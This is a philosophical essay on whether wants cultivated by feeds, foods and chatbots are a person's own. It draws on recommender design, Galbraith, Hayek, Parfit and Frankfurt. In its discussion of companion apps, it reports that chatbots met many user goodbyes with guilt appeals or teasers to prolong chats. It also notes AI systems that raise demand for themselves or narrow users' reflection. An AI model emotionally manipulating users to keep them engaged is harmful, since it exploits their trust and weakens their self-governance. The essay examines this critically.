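# Whether Preferences Shaped by Engineered Stimuli Are a Person's Own

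## What it means for a preference to be one's own, and how products shape preferences

People's wants come from their bodies, their parents and friends, habit and advertising. Some now come from products whose makers measure how people use them and adjust them until people come back for more. Social media feeds and many snack foods, mobile games and chatbots work this way. Someone who has used such a product for a year may want it as steadily as she wants anything else. Philosophers disagree about whether such a want is her own in a sense that gives others a reason to respect it.

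The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a comparison from somebody's point of view. For example, a person may prefer another video to an hour's sleep. A desire needs only one object, such as the video, and *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) accordingly treats a preference as a comparison between desires. In everyday speech, people use "want" for both, which is clear enough when the alternative is obvious.

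Preference differs from choice, though economists have sometimes tried to merge them. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by what people choose, without reference to their states of mind. One objection is that people also have preferences about things they can't choose. Nobody gets to choose which lottery prize to win, for example, but people would rather win the large one. The difference is important for feeds and apps because a company sees what its users choose but has to guess what they prefer.

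An *engineered stimulus* is a product, feed, food or conversation that someone has designed or optimised to make people want more of it. A *cultivated preference* is one that someone else's deliberate design or optimisation produced or greatly strengthened. Neither term implies wrongdoing. A teacher who sets out to make her pupils love poetry, and succeeds, has given them a cultivated preference. Kanwal and Tran (2026) point out in *Constructive Alignment* that moral education since Aristotle has openly aimed to shape desire. A preference can also be cultivated without anyone foreseeing it. If a company tunes a feed to bring people back, and one user comes to care about lawn-mower racing as a result, his taste is a cultivated preference.

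*Autonomy* means governing one's own life by motives that are one's own. Theories of autonomy often combine two kinds of condition, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003). Competency conditions concern abilities such as rational thought and self-control, while authenticity conditions require that the motives in some sense belong to the person. Someone can also be autonomous in general but not in one part of life, like an addicted smoker who runs everything else competently. Most of the argument about engineered stimuli concerns single preferences of this sort. A woman who scrolls too much may have lost control of her scrolling, but it would be odd to say she has lost the capacity to run her life.

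Any theory of what makes a preference one's own should allow that most adults have basic autonomy, because legal responsibility, equal political standing and protection from interference all depend on it. A test that rules out every preference with outside causes is too strict, since all preferences have outside causes and none would pass.

*Authenticity* as an ideal in its own right is somewhat more demanding. Every desire a person has is hers in the sense that she is the one who has it, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authenticity* (2014) describes a further requirement, that her desires also express who she really is. Someone can be autonomous without meeting this requirement if she acts on reasons she has weighed for herself but leads a life that does not fit how she understands herself. In the dispute about engineered wants, "one's own" mostly has the meaning that the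 authenticity conditions on autonomy try to capture, which is that the preference has standing as part of how the person governs herself. The parties disagree about what gives it that standing. One popular answer appeals to second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires, such as wishing one did not want to watch another video.

### Four separate questions

Whether a preference is a person's own is usually mixed up with three other questions: whether satisfying it is good for her, whether she is responsible for acting on it, and whether whoever shaped it did wrong. An example from the philosopher Etienne Brown's *Recommended Selves* (2025) helps to separate these questions, although he uses it for another purpose. A lawyer chose her career only to please her parents. She wants the job enough to turn up every day, but she regrets the choice and would rather be a painter.

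On Brown's account, her desire to practise law is not authentically hers because she does not endorse it on reflection. Practising law may still be good for her, since perhaps she would be poor and lonely as a painter, while the office keeps her solvent and in company. A preference can also be a person's own and bad for him, as when a mountaineer cares about nothing as wholeheartedly as the climb that kills him. To deal with such cases, many philosophers who define welfare as the satisfaction of preferences count only the preferences a person would have if she were calm, well informed and free of errors in reasoning. Even then, someone can satisfy a preference that is entirely her own without benefiting from it, because people also have preferences about justice, tradition and the lives of others.

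If the lawyer neglects a client, she is responsible for it, whatever drew her into the profession. People are responsible even for traits they dislike in themselves, and critics cite this against theories on which approving of one's own traits is what makes a person autonomous. Some theories do tie responsibility to autonomy, but only to autonomy as a general competence, which the lawyer plainly has.

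A woman's parents may have bullied her into wanting to go to law school, or they may only have smiled whenever she mentioned it. Her desire could be the same in either case. Wrongdoing can also leave everyone's wants unchanged, as when a salesman lies but fails to make a sale.

Whether a company behaved badly and whether its users really want its product are separate questions. It is a mistake to conclude from the company's bad behavior that users don't really want the product, or to conclude that the company did nothing wrong because they do.

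### How a feed chooses what to show

A recommender system is software that picks the few items a user will see from a large pool. Platforms keep the details of their systems secret, but Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022), in *How Platform Recommenders Work*, pieced together the common design from company blog posts, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents. Moderation comes first and removes or flags items that break the platform's rules. Candidate generation then narrows the remaining pool. The pool can run to billions of items, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025), so this step must use little computation per item. A feed built around the accounts a user follows gathers their recent posts, while other feeds use a small, rough model to narrow the pool to about 500 items that might interest the user.

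Ranking does the main work. For each remaining item, models that have learned from past behaviour predict how likely this user is to like it, comment on it or share it, and how long she will look at it. In effect the system estimates how people similar to her engaged with posts similar to this one. It then multiplies each prediction by a weight, adds up the results and sorts the items by their totals. Thorburn and colleagues give a simplified version of the sum, which Brown reproduces:

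Value = 1 × Pr(like) + 3 × Pr(comment) + 10 × Pr(share) + 4 × (expected dwell time) − 6 × Pr(fake account) − 7 × Pr(low-quality news) − 10 × Pr(clickbait)

Pr stands for probability, and dwell time is how long the user spends looking at the item. The three subtracted terms penalise material the platform does not want to spread. The weights are illustrative, and real platforms use longer sums with their own weights.

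Some invented numbers show how the formula works. Suppose a friend's holiday photograph has a 30% chance of a like, a 5% chance of a comment, a 1% chance of a share and an expected dwell time of 0.1 minutes (six seconds). It scores 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.40 = 0.95. A video of strangers quarrelling in a car park has a 5% chance of a like, a 10% chance of a comment, a 3% chance of a share and an expected dwell time of 0.5 minutes. Even with a penalty for a 10% chance that it is clickbait, it scores 0.05 + 0.30 + 0.30 + 2.00 − 1.00 = 1.65. The system ranks the video above the photograph, though the user is six times more likely to like the photograph. A final re-ranking step spreads out items that are too similar, and the user sees the top of the list.

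No term in the sum represents what the user would approve of on reflection. Brown gives the example of someone who stops at a video for twelve seconds. He may enjoy such videos, think them a waste of time, be watching out of hatred, or have stopped scrolling because his spouse was talking to him. The dwell time is the same in each case. Platforms do have some signs of disapproval, such as a tap on Instagram's "See Fewer Posts Like This", which can carry a negative weight, but these depend on the user making the effort to give them.

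Taken alone, the formula predicts what people will do today and sorts content accordingly, with no aim of changing their tastes. Repeated use can still change them, because whatever a user watches becomes data for the next prediction and, as Franklin and colleagues stress, people come to like what they have been doing as well as doing what they like. Behaviour and preference can therefore keep shaping each other. Some platforms also let an algorithm choose the formula's weights to raise retention, the share of users who keep coming back. Weights that create a new taste could then outperform weights that only serve an existing one, even if no engineer intended to create that taste.

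Food makers can adjust sugar, salt, fat and texture until tasters reach for more. Because food preferences depend partly on habit, eating the product can also strengthen the taste for it. Companion chatbots, which play a friend or partner in conversation, can use what they say to keep users from leaving. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had the language model GPT-4o play a user saying goodbye to popular companion apps. The apps responded to 37% of the goodbyes with an appeal to guilt, a hint at something they hadn't yet told the user, or a similar tactic to prolong the chat.

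### Stronger wants, new wants and new standards

Such products can change a person in at least three ways. They can strengthen a want she already had, install one she did not have, or alter the standards by which she judges her wants. Someone who always liked football clips and now watches forty a night has a stronger want. Someone newly converted to lawn-mower racing has a new one. A man who used to think an evening of clips was wasted and now thinks it well spent has changed his standards, though he may watch no more than before.

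Kanwal and Tran sort preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments about what sort of person to be, and abstract values. A product can strengthen an existing preference or install a new one without affecting anything beyond short-term wants, while changing a person's standards affects their commitments or values. The layers organize a large and varied literature, and the boundaries between them are presumably blurred in any actual person.

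People can come to want something more without enjoying it more. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of an AI model that ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. Participants talked with their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. At the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, and by the twentieth the difference had shrunk to 4 points. Yet at the end of the month, people with warm versions were about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, and their emotional and social health was no better. Psychologists describe this as a separation between wanting and liking.

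The effects are modest and based largely on self-reports. Participants' sadness at the end of conversations rose mainly in the last week, and that may be because they were about to lose daily access to the model. But because participants were randomly assigned to versions, the extra demand for companionship is hard to attribute to a prior liking for warm chatbots. The warm versions also moved people about 14 points towards seeing the AI as a friend rather than a tool, which looks more like a change in how they saw the AI than a stronger desire for it.

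Some preferences change only because beliefs do. A woman who stops believing that fluoride prevents cavities may switch toothpaste while caring just as much about her teeth. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that even addiction, fashion and the effects of marketing fit this pattern, with only information, prices and income changing while underlying preferences stay the same. If they were right, no product would create a basic want, and much of the worry about engineered stimuli would become a worry about misinformation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives reasons to doubt them. Formal models in which only beliefs change require rather strong constraints, and most people can remember losing a childhood pleasure without learning anything new about it.

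A feed can also bring out a want that a person already had. The BBC journalist Ellie House, whom Brown discusses, realised that she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters. Brown counts this as self-knowledge, prompted by the recommendations but reached through her own reflection. He also warns that users cannot see why a system chose what it showed them. Someone who concludes from his feed that he behaves like a certain kind of person may have received those posts because of the neighbourhood he lives in. It can be very hard for observers, and often for the person himself, to tell whether a product brought out an existing want or created a new one.

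### Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev

Four invented people differ in how they regard their wants and in how they came to have them.

Ana scrolls through short videos for hours most nights. She minds the lost sleep, but she also wishes she did not want to scroll.

Ben scrolls for as long as Ana does, and he thinks it is a good use of his evenings and has no wish to want anything else. He came to this view through months of using the feed. Nobody has explained to him how that happened, and he has not asked. A ranking formula like the one above could give him and Ana the same scores, based on the same clips and the same hours.

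Chloe disliked exercise and asked an app to make her want it. The app used techniques she never noticed, and she now looks forward to her runs. Franklin and colleagues take a distinction from the philosopher Ben Colburn, who objects to unconscious ways of changing preferences because the person cannot correctly understand why she has the resulting preference, but accepts learning and the deliberate planning of one's own character. Chloe's case has features of both, because she planned the change herself but did not notice how it happened.

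Dev prefers a companion chatbot to people. He formed this preference when he had no friends nearby, so it may be what philosophers call an adaptive preference, one that a person forms by adjusting, usually without noticing, to the options he has. His habit is not especially unusual, since a third of the adults whom Kirk and colleagues surveyed before their trial had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. The chatbot's makers did not cause Dev's isolation, but they designed the product he turned to when he was isolated.

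## The view that a preference counts whatever its cause

Ben thinks he spends his evenings well, but he got that opinion from the feed, along with his taste for clips. One might wonder whether a company does someone any good by supplying what it taught him to want. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith raised this doubt about consumer goods in general in *The Affluent Society* (1998), first published in 1958. One answer to him is the *face-value view*, which holds that a preference counts whatever its cause.

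### Galbraith and Hayek

Galbraith argued against the belief that a rich country should keep putting production first because its people still want more goods. He thought their wants could justify more production only if they arose independently of it. He imagined a man whom demons assail every morning with a passion for silk shirts, kitchenware or orange squash. If the demons come on their own, it makes sense to find the man his shirts. But if he raised them himself, and satisfying his cravings makes the demons worse, having fewer demons might help him more than having more goods. Galbraith thought an affluent society was like the second case, since the process that satisfies its wants also creates them. He called this the dependence effect.

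The effect can work passively, when people see what their neighbours have and want it too, or actively, when producers advertise. Galbraith put spending on advertising in 1987 at about $110 billion, though he acknowledged that not all of it went into creating wants. He argued that a want that depends on persuasion can't be very urgent, because nobody has to tell a hungry man that he needs food.

He drew two conclusions. The weaker is that nobody can assume people are better off at a higher level of output, because the extra goods may only be satisfying extra wants that came with them. The much stronger one is that meeting demand that would not exist without contrivance has zero usefulness. He accepted that wants could have "bizarre, frivolous or even immoral origins" and still be worth satisfying. He objected only where satisfying wants produces them.

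Friedrich Hayek, also an economist, replied in a 1961 essay reprinted in *Hayek for the 21st Century* (2025). He agreed that people would want few of the amenities of civilisation if nobody supplied them. He thought the innate wants were probably only food, shelter and sex, and that people learn the rest by seeing others enjoy things. But he argued that if wants are unimportant because they aren't innate, then so is "the whole cultural achievement of man". Nobody wanted novels before there were novels, and Hayek said his own taste for Jane Austen and Anthony Trollope did not originate with him. Schools try to give children a taste for poetry and even employ writers to do it. He saw nothing reprehensible in this and did not think a pupil's love of poetry was worth less because a teacher had produced it.

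Literature is a good example for Hayek because it closely fits Galbraith's description. Writing and publishing books creates the want for books, so the example counts against the strong conclusion even if one restricts that conclusion to wants created by the process that satisfies them.

Hayek also distinguished learned wants from the desire for status. John Maynard Keynes, whom Galbraith quoted, had divided needs into those people feel regardless of what their neighbours have and those whose satisfaction makes them feel superior. Hayek thought most wants fall into neither class. Someone can want to hear a string quartet without wanting to outdo anybody, even though she could only have learned about string quartets from other people. Spending to keep up appearances also doesn't show that people's other needs are met. Hayek remembered Europeans who went short of food in order to dress respectably.

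Hayek's reply seems to defeat the strong conclusion but not the weaker one. Austen's readers are plausibly better off for wanting to read her, but presumably because of what her novels are like to read. The fact that a want arose and was satisfied wouldn't be enough to show a gain. Hayek's examples are also all tastes that educated people admire. The same reasoning implies that a gambler's taste for slot machines matters no less if a casino produced it.

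A consistent defender of the face-value view accepts this, and has a respectable reason to. If some people may discount other people's wants because of where those wants came from, somebody has to decide which wants to discount. Hayek thought that Galbraith's argument, had it worked, would have justified coercing people into spending their income on purposes Galbraith approved of. This worry about *paternalism*, overriding or steering a person's choice for their own good, probably attracts more people to the view than any theory of welfare does. Some defenders of advertising want a firmer basis. The philosopher Robert Arrington, for example, appealed to consumers' approval of the desires that advertising gives them.

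Hayek conceded that Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity" if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers will want. He was sure that none could, because each competes with many others, and even a consumer who heard from only one seller would soon feel the much stronger influence of other people's example. A social media feed weakens both safeguards. It adjusts to each user separately, and much of what she sees of other people's example comes through its ranking.

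No feed or chatbot is known to determine what people want. The warm chatbots that Kirk and colleagues tested had only a modest effect on people's wish for AI companionship. So Hayek's factual claim, read literally, probably still holds. But if complete control over someone's wants would give Galbraith's conclusions some validity, a good deal of control would seem to give them some too.

### Advertising with tastes held fixed

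Another group of economists denied that advertising creates basic wants. Stigler and Becker proposed that underlying preferences stay fixed, and they explained acquired tastes as a gain in skill. Someone who listens to a lot of music gets better at appreciating it, so each further hour gives her more enjoyment. She listens more than she used to, but she wanted musical enjoyment all along. By the same reasoning, months of watching clips have made Ben better at enjoying them.

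In 1993 Becker and Kevin Murphy extended the approach to advertising. They treated an advertisement as a complement to the product, as butter is to bread, where having more of one makes the other worth more. In the function U(x, A), x is how much of the product a consumer has and A is how much advertising for it she has seen, and U is higher for situations she prefers. If the two are complements, an extra unit of x adds more to U when A is higher. An advertising campaign raises A but does not change the function U.

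An advantage of a fixed U is that it supplies the single standard needed to compare how well off someone is with and without a campaign. Becker and Murphy did not assume that advertisements do people good. They allowed that people may dislike advertisements, and they explained free television programmes as compensation for watching them.

Assuming that a person's tastes are fixed does not settle what those tastes are. Suppose a woman values a fizzy drink at 2 and going without it at 0, and after a campaign she would pay up to 5 for the drink. The drink may now be worth 5 to her, with going without still worth 0. The campaign has then added to her enjoyment, and she is 3 better off with the drink than she was before. Or the drink may still be worth 2, and going without may have fallen to −3 because the campaign has made her feel that she lacks something. She is then only as well off with the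 drink as she was before, and worse off if the shop runs out. The difference between having the drink and going without is 5 in both cases, so she buys the same number of drinks at the same prices.

Galbraith had the second case in mind when he wrote that production fills a void it has itself created. We cannot tell from her purchases which case she is in. It would help to know whether she would pay to see the advertisements or to avoid them, but people rarely get to make that choice knowing how it will affect their tastes. The claim that her tastes have not changed is also partly a matter of wording. She ranks drinks differently against other things when A is high, and most people would call that a new taste. Calling it an old taste under new conditions doesn't show that the advertiser left her wants alone.

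### Parfit's addictive drug

In "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best", an appendix to *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit devised a case in which one person openly causes another to have a desire and then satisfies it completely. Parfit is discussing welfare, so the case bears on whether satisfying a preference benefits the person whatever caused it. One could reject that claim and still think that other people ought to respect the preference.

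Parfit argues against what he calls summative theories. On such a theory, how well a life goes is the sum of a positive number for each fulfilled desire and a negative number for each unfulfilled one, with larger numbers for stronger desires. He imagines that someone who knows you accept such a theory offers to improve your life by injecting you with an addictive drug. You will then wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful in itself, but it becomes very painful if you don't satisfy it within an hour. You will always have plenty of the drug. The injections feel neither good nor bad, and you will spend the rest of each day as you do now.

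You would presumably prefer not to become an addict, and you would regret it afterwards. But the regret might be mild, since the only drawbacks are some inconvenience and a dislike of being addicted to anything. The invented numbers below give the score for one day.

| Desire | Strength | Score without the drug | Score with the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary desires | 20 | +20 | +20 |
| Not to be an addict | 10 | +10 | −10 |
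| The morning injection | 50 | none | +50 |
| Total for the day | | 30 | 60 |

Over a year the drug raises the total from 10,950 to 21,900. On the summative theory, whoever injected you has doubled your welfare. Parfit finds this implausible, since you have only acquired a series of desires you did not want and then got rid of them one by one.

The problem is worse than the case suggests, because the supply doesn't have to be reliable. If the drug fails to arrive on three mornings in ten, and we ignore the pain, the craving still adds an average of 0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 50 = 20 a day. That brings the total to 30, which leaves you no worse off than if you had never had the drug. More generally, a desire of strength s that you satisfy with probability p adds s(2p − 1) on average, which is positive whenever you satisfy the desire more than half the time.

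So anyone who wants to raise your total should plant strong desires that are easy to satisfy and discourage difficult ambitions. A wish to learn Spanish with a strength of 50 and a 40% chance of success contributes −10 on average, so you would score higher without it. A recommender system rewarded for satisfying whatever its user wants at each moment would have the same incentives.

Parfit rejects the proposal to fix the sum by leaving out any desire that the person would prefer not to have. Someone in great pain strongly desires not to be in that state, and would certainly prefer not to have that desire. If unwanted desires didn't count, her desire to be out of pain wouldn't count, and it would follow, absurdly, that the pain isn't bad for her.

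### Counting fewer wants

Parfit suggests counting only what he calls global preferences, which are about a whole life or about some part of it considered as a whole. Both before and after the injection, you would prefer a life without the addiction. The desire you feel each morning is not about your life as a whole, so it isn't counted. In another example, Parfit compares fifty years of great happiness, achievement and love with an endless life that is barely worth living but has a few small pleasures every day. If one adds up daily satisfactions, the endless life eventually comes out better. Parfit would prefer the fifty years, and this preference counts because it is global.

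Chris Heathwood, in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, defends the simple sum against both examples. On the endless life, he argues that a hundred years at about 95% of the original quality would be better than the fifty, two hundred years at slightly lower quality would be better still, and so on until one reaches the long and drab life. It's hard to find the step at which doubling the length stops being an improvement. But this reasoning depends on adding years, which limits its use in defending feeds, because an hour of clips replaces an hour of something else.

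Heathwood objects that the drug case may not be possible. He finds it hard to imagine someone who strongly wants an injection, knows she is having it and goes on wanting it throughout, yet gets no pleasure from it. Parfit himself holds that an experience is pleasant if one wants it while having it. Heathwood argues that if the injections are pleasant, they are no worse than a morning coffee that one craves and always gets. The word "addicted" would then be misleading, since addiction normally involves distress or harm. Your preference against the injections would be like the discomfort of someone whose severe religious upbringing has left her averse to innocent pleasures. It would be best to lose the aversion, but if she can't, she should enjoy the pleasures anyway.

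The comparison with coffee is persuasive if the injections are enjoyable. But then the enjoyment seems to be what does you good, and a satisfied want without enjoyment might be worth nothing. How much people want something can also differ somewhat from how much they like it, as seems to have happened in that trial, though Parfit's case is much more extreme because it involves no enjoyment at all. Heathwood himself accepts, in a note, the connection between desire and pleasure for only one sense of "desire".

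He also complains that Parfit never makes clear which preferences are global. The young Parfit's hope of becoming a philosopher was about a career, so it wasn't strictly about his whole life. If a preference can be global by being about a part of life considered as a whole, it isn't obvious why this morning's injection can't be such a part.

Engineered stimuli raise a further difficulty. Parfit's addict keeps her preference against the drug, so the global theory gives the answer he wants. Ben has lost whatever preference he once had for other kinds of evening, and his present preference for a life with the feed is as global as hers. Parfit does discuss preferences that depend on what one chose. He imagines that he would be glad to have stayed in with *King Lear* if he stayed in, and glad to have gone to a party if he went, and he proposes comparing how glad he would be in each case. By this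 test, the better life for Ben is the one he would be gladder to have, so a product can come out ahead in this comparison by making its users very glad that they use it. There is still an incentive to plant preferences, but now they are preferences about whole lives.

The other way to defend adding up satisfied desires is to count only the wants a person had before anyone intervened. The morning craving then counts for nothing. Heathwood describes a case that makes this attractive. A billionaire offers you a new city, new friends and a new career, none of which appeals to you, along with a drug that will gradually make you want all of them and stop missing your old life. If you accepted, far more of your desires would be satisfied than if you stayed as you are. Most people would refuse because of what they want now.

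Yet counting only a person's earlier wants leads to bad advice about ordinary life. It implies that someone with no desire to try an unfamiliar cuisine gains nothing by trying it, even if she would love it, and that Hayek's pupils gain nothing from learning to love poetry. The rule is also hard to apply to a woman who has used feeds since she was twelve, because she may have few adult preferences from before the intervention to go back to. And anyone who adopts it has abandoned the face-value view, because the rule discounts a want based on how the person came to have it.

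Heathwood concludes that the new life the billionaire offers would be better for him, but that he would still refuse it and that refusing is not irrational. This suggests a more moderate position, on which satisfying a planted want benefits a person but nobody may plant one without her agreement. Someone who takes this position can condemn the man with the syringe, but only as a benefactor who should have asked first, and many people will feel that this gets the case wrong.

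### Recommender systems and measures of welfare

The face-value view is useful to companies that run recommender systems, because they can claim to give people what they want and leave it to users to decide what is worth wanting. In *Like It or Not*, a paper for the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) examine the version of this claim that is common in research on such systems. On the usual account, a system estimates a user's preferences and uses the estimate to recommend items that are good for her. Khosrowi and Beck point out that this justifies the system by its effects on welfare, measured by preference satisfaction, and they call the justification "severely undertheorized and defective".

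They object that the research has no coherent account of how choice, preference and welfare are related, and that it relies on older economic theories that decades of work in behavioural science and philosophy have contradicted. They question whether the systems have genuine information about the preferences that matter for welfare, and they propose a research programme to identify those preferences.

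This objection applies even if no system ever changes anyone's tastes. The man who watched a video for twelve seconds because his spouse was talking to him did not thereby show a preference for it. Someone who believes that every preference counts still has to know what the preferences are, so a platform that has only clicks and viewing times is not yet justified in appealing to the face-value view.

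If the systems do change tastes, the problem gets harder. In the preprint *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) considers what economists should count as value if AI comes to do much of the world's cognitive work. To avoid judging how people should live, welfare economists often rely on preferences, choices or willingness to pay. Ruan argues that this restraint works only if the preferences are evidence from outside the system being evaluated. But an AI system that recommends, persuades and personalises may be good at "satisfying wants it helps to induce, intensify, or narrow". An AI assistant could also pursue a person's stated goal while gradually making her less able to reconsider it.

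Economists sometimes value free online services by asking people how much money they would accept to go without one for a month. Suppose a woman would accept £10 when she first joins a feed and £40 a year later. As with the fizzy drink, we can't tell from the increase whether she enjoys the feed more or only finds it more unpleasant to be without. Ruan notes that manipulated preferences are a problem for such methods.

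The argument is conceptual and includes no estimate of the error in existing measures. That error is presumably small for a product that hardly affects people's tastes, and largest where one company's system both shapes a want and records how well it has satisfied it. Ruan's conclusion is then close to Galbraith's weaker one, except that personalised software shapes wants more precisely than advertising does. Ruan goes further by contrasting the satisfaction of an induced preference with an informed commitment that the person endorses and can revise. But an induced preference can also become such a commitment, as when a pupil learns to love poetry at school and is glad of it.

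### Verdicts on the four cases

On the face-value view, Ana's desire to scroll counts, and so does her wish not to have that desire. If we add up all her desires, the total probably favors scrolling, because the desire comes back every night and the feed always satisfies it. If we count only her preferences about her life as a whole, we should help her stop. The view therefore doesn't settle what to do about Ana until its defender chooses between these two versions.

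Ben's case is simpler. He wants the clips and also prefers a life with them in it, so his preference counts in either version. It makes no difference that he acquired it from the feed.

On the face-value view, Chloe's pleasure in running counts too, and the techniques she never noticed are irrelevant. Her pleasure would count even if one looked only at what she wanted before she used the app, because she had asked for the change. Ben's case lacks this support, but the difference doesn't matter to a defender of the face-value view, who considers only what each of them wants now.

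Dev's preference for his chatbot counts as much as it would if he had forty friends and preferred the chatbot to all of them. If he would also like human company, that desire counts too. His isolation explains why he came to prefer the chatbot, but on this view the cause of a preference is never a reason to discount it.

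## The view that a preference is yours if you endorse it

On the *endorsement view*, a preference is your own if, on reflection, you approve of having it and acting on it. Ana doesn't approve of her preference for scrolling. Her craving to scroll is probably stronger than her wish not to have it, but the view gives the wish special standing because it is about the craving, which is itself only about clips. Philosophers call the view hierarchical because it ranks some of a person's desires above others.

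### Frankfurt's three addicts

The best-known version of this view is in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's 1971 article "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person". Frankfurt asked what distinguishes persons from other creatures and built his answer from a few definitions, which Pomona College's course notes cover one at a time.

A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as Ana's desire to watch another clip or her desire to go to sleep. The one that moves her to act is her *will*, so on a bad night her will is to watch. Her wish to be without the desire to watch is a second-order desire. Frankfurt pointed out that people can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. He imagined a doctor who treats drug addicts and wants to feel their craving so that he can understand them, but does not want to take the drug. Someone who wants a particular desire to move her to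 act has what Frankfurt called a *second-order volition*. The doctor has no such volition in favour of the craving. Frankfurt thought that having second-order volitions was essential to being a person.

Harry Frankfurt called a creature a *wanton* if it has desires but no second-order volitions, which are desires about which of its desires will move it to act. Animals and small children are wantons, and so are some adults. A wanton may reason well about how to get what he wants, but he doesn't care which of his desires moves him.

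Frankfurt compared three drug addicts. The unwilling addict hates his craving, struggles against it and takes the drug anyway. He can say that a force other than his own makes him take it. The wanton addict may also have conflicting desires, such as a desire for the drug and a desire to keep his job, but he has no preference about which one he acts on. The willing addict is delighted with his craving and wants it to move him.

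The willing addict would crave the drug whatever he thought about craving it, so Frankfurt denied that his will is free. But Frankfurt held that the addict still takes the drug "freely and of his own free will", because he wants to be moved by his desire for it. On this account, a person can be unable to stop wanting something and still act on a want that is fully his. The moral philosopher T. M. Scanlon describes the match between the addict's desire and his approval as only a coincidence.

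The philosopher Gerald Dworkin developed a similar theory of autonomy in the 1970s and revised it in a 1988 book. One of his examples is Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering for the rocks. While the Sirens sing, he wants to be released, but the sailors respect his earlier decision not to act on that desire and ignore his pleas. In the later version of Dworkin's theory, autonomy is mainly a capacity to reflect on one's desires and to accept them or try to change them. Ana could have this capacity in full and still give in to her craving on most nights. Dworkin also required *procedural independence*, meaning that a person's approval counts only if other people have not influenced her reflection in ways that undermine it.

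Scanlon notes that over twenty-five years Frankfurt's emphasis shifted from the conflict between a craving and a wish to conflicts among a person's higher-order desires. If Ana thinks on some nights that she has earned her hour of clips and on others that it is a waste of her life, it is unclear which desire she wants to win. Frankfurt called a person *wholehearted* when she is not divided in this way, even if she still has the craving. *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* (Peeters, 2016) discusses his example of a man who wants to congratulate an acquaintance on a success but notices a jealous wish to hurt him. If the man sides firmly with the wish to congratulate, the jealousy may remain, but Frankfurt holds that it is now in conflict with the man himself and no longer merely with another of his desires.

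### Why approval might matter

The endorsement view is arguably the best account of cases like Ana's, because it doesn't require a list of good desires or a desire with no outside cause. A monk who approves of wanting silence and a man who approves of wanting to race lawn mowers both have preferences of their own, whichever of them lives better. Hayek's pupils got their love of poetry from their teachers, but it is still theirs if they are glad to have it.

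The view also explains why an unwanted craving can feel foreign to the person who has it, which treating a person as a sum of desires does not. Most people know what it is like to watch themselves reach for a phone. Suppose Ana asks a friend to take hers away at eleven and then begs for it back. If the friend refuses, as Odysseus's sailors refused to untie him, the refusal frustrates Ana's strongest desire at that moment, but few people would call it disrespectful.

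Frankfurt's definitions even help with Parfit's example of a person in great pain, whose desire for relief would not count under a rule that excludes unwanted desires. A defender of Frankfurt can reply that, while she is in pain, she wants this desire to move her to take a painkiller. That is a second-order volition, so on Frankfurt's view the desire for relief is her own.

One reason to doubt this test is that people may not apply it evenly. In a case from the Experimental Philosophy Blog, Sandra feels an aversion to heroin, but her friends use it, and she wishes she could lose the aversion and fit in. She rejects her aversion just as an addict might reject a craving, so if rejecting a desire were enough to make it alien, Sandra's aversion would be alien to her. Many readers will suspect that the aversion is the more genuine part of her, perhaps because they think she is right to avoid heroin.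 Likewise, Ana's craving may seem alien to us partly because we have a low opinion of scrolling.

Another doubt is that people sometimes disown what is theirs. Sayre-McCord and Smith, in *Desires…and Beliefs…of One's Own*, argue that an alcoholic can sincerely want her desire to drink not to move her, even though the desire is so central to who she is that denying this would be disingenuous. They propose that a belief or desire is a person's own, in one sense, when it is stable under experience, new information and reflection. By that measure, a taste for clips that has survived five years of regret might be Ana's own. But they allow that Frankfurt may have described what a person *willingly* owns, which they treat as a separate question from what she is like. What Ana willingly owns seems more relevant when a company or a friend is deciding whether to serve her craving. If the craving is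 stable, she will probably go on scrolling, but that doesn't give us a reason to help her do it.

### The taste for cola

Philosophers debating advertising tested the endorsement view on manufactured desires. Aylsworth traces the main steps of this debate in *Autonomy and Manipulation*. In 1982 Arrington defended advertisers by appealing to Frankfurt and Dworkin. He argued that if an advertisement gives a man a desire for Coca-Cola, the desire is autonomous as long as the man accepts it on reflection. Arrington thought that he himself accepted most of the desires that advertising gave him. His most vivid evidence was that he often bought the same product again "without regret or remorse".

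Repeat buying proves little by itself, since Ana also comes back every night. Arrington's example depends on the absence of regret, which is weaker than approval. A man can drink cola for thirty years without regret because he has never thought about it. Frankfurt would call him a wanton if he were like that about everything, but this man has only failed to form a view about cola. Many people must likewise have formed no view about their feeds.

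The philosopher Roger Crisp replied to Arrington in 1987. He accepted that people may approve of wanting cola, but he argued that most of them also have a strong second-order desire "not to be manipulated by others without our knowledge". A desire that comes from manipulation will therefore always conflict with at least one of their second-order desires, however pleasant the drink. Crisp also argued that a choice produced by such manipulation is neither rational nor free. If a campaign works by linking cola with an unconscious longing for youth, the drinker can't weigh that longing when he decides what to buy, because he doesn't know that it is influencing him.

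Arrington and Crisp also disagreed about what counts as manipulation. Arrington held that advertisers manipulate people only if they ensure all the conditions necessary for the purchase, and no advertisement makes its viewers thirsty. Crisp answered by imagining an evil genius who makes him dance a jig by working on a desire he already has. The genius doesn't supply every condition of the dance, yet he plainly manipulates Crisp. Crisp seems right. A feed's designers also rely on desires that users already have, such as curiosity or loneliness, and this doesn't show that the users are in control.

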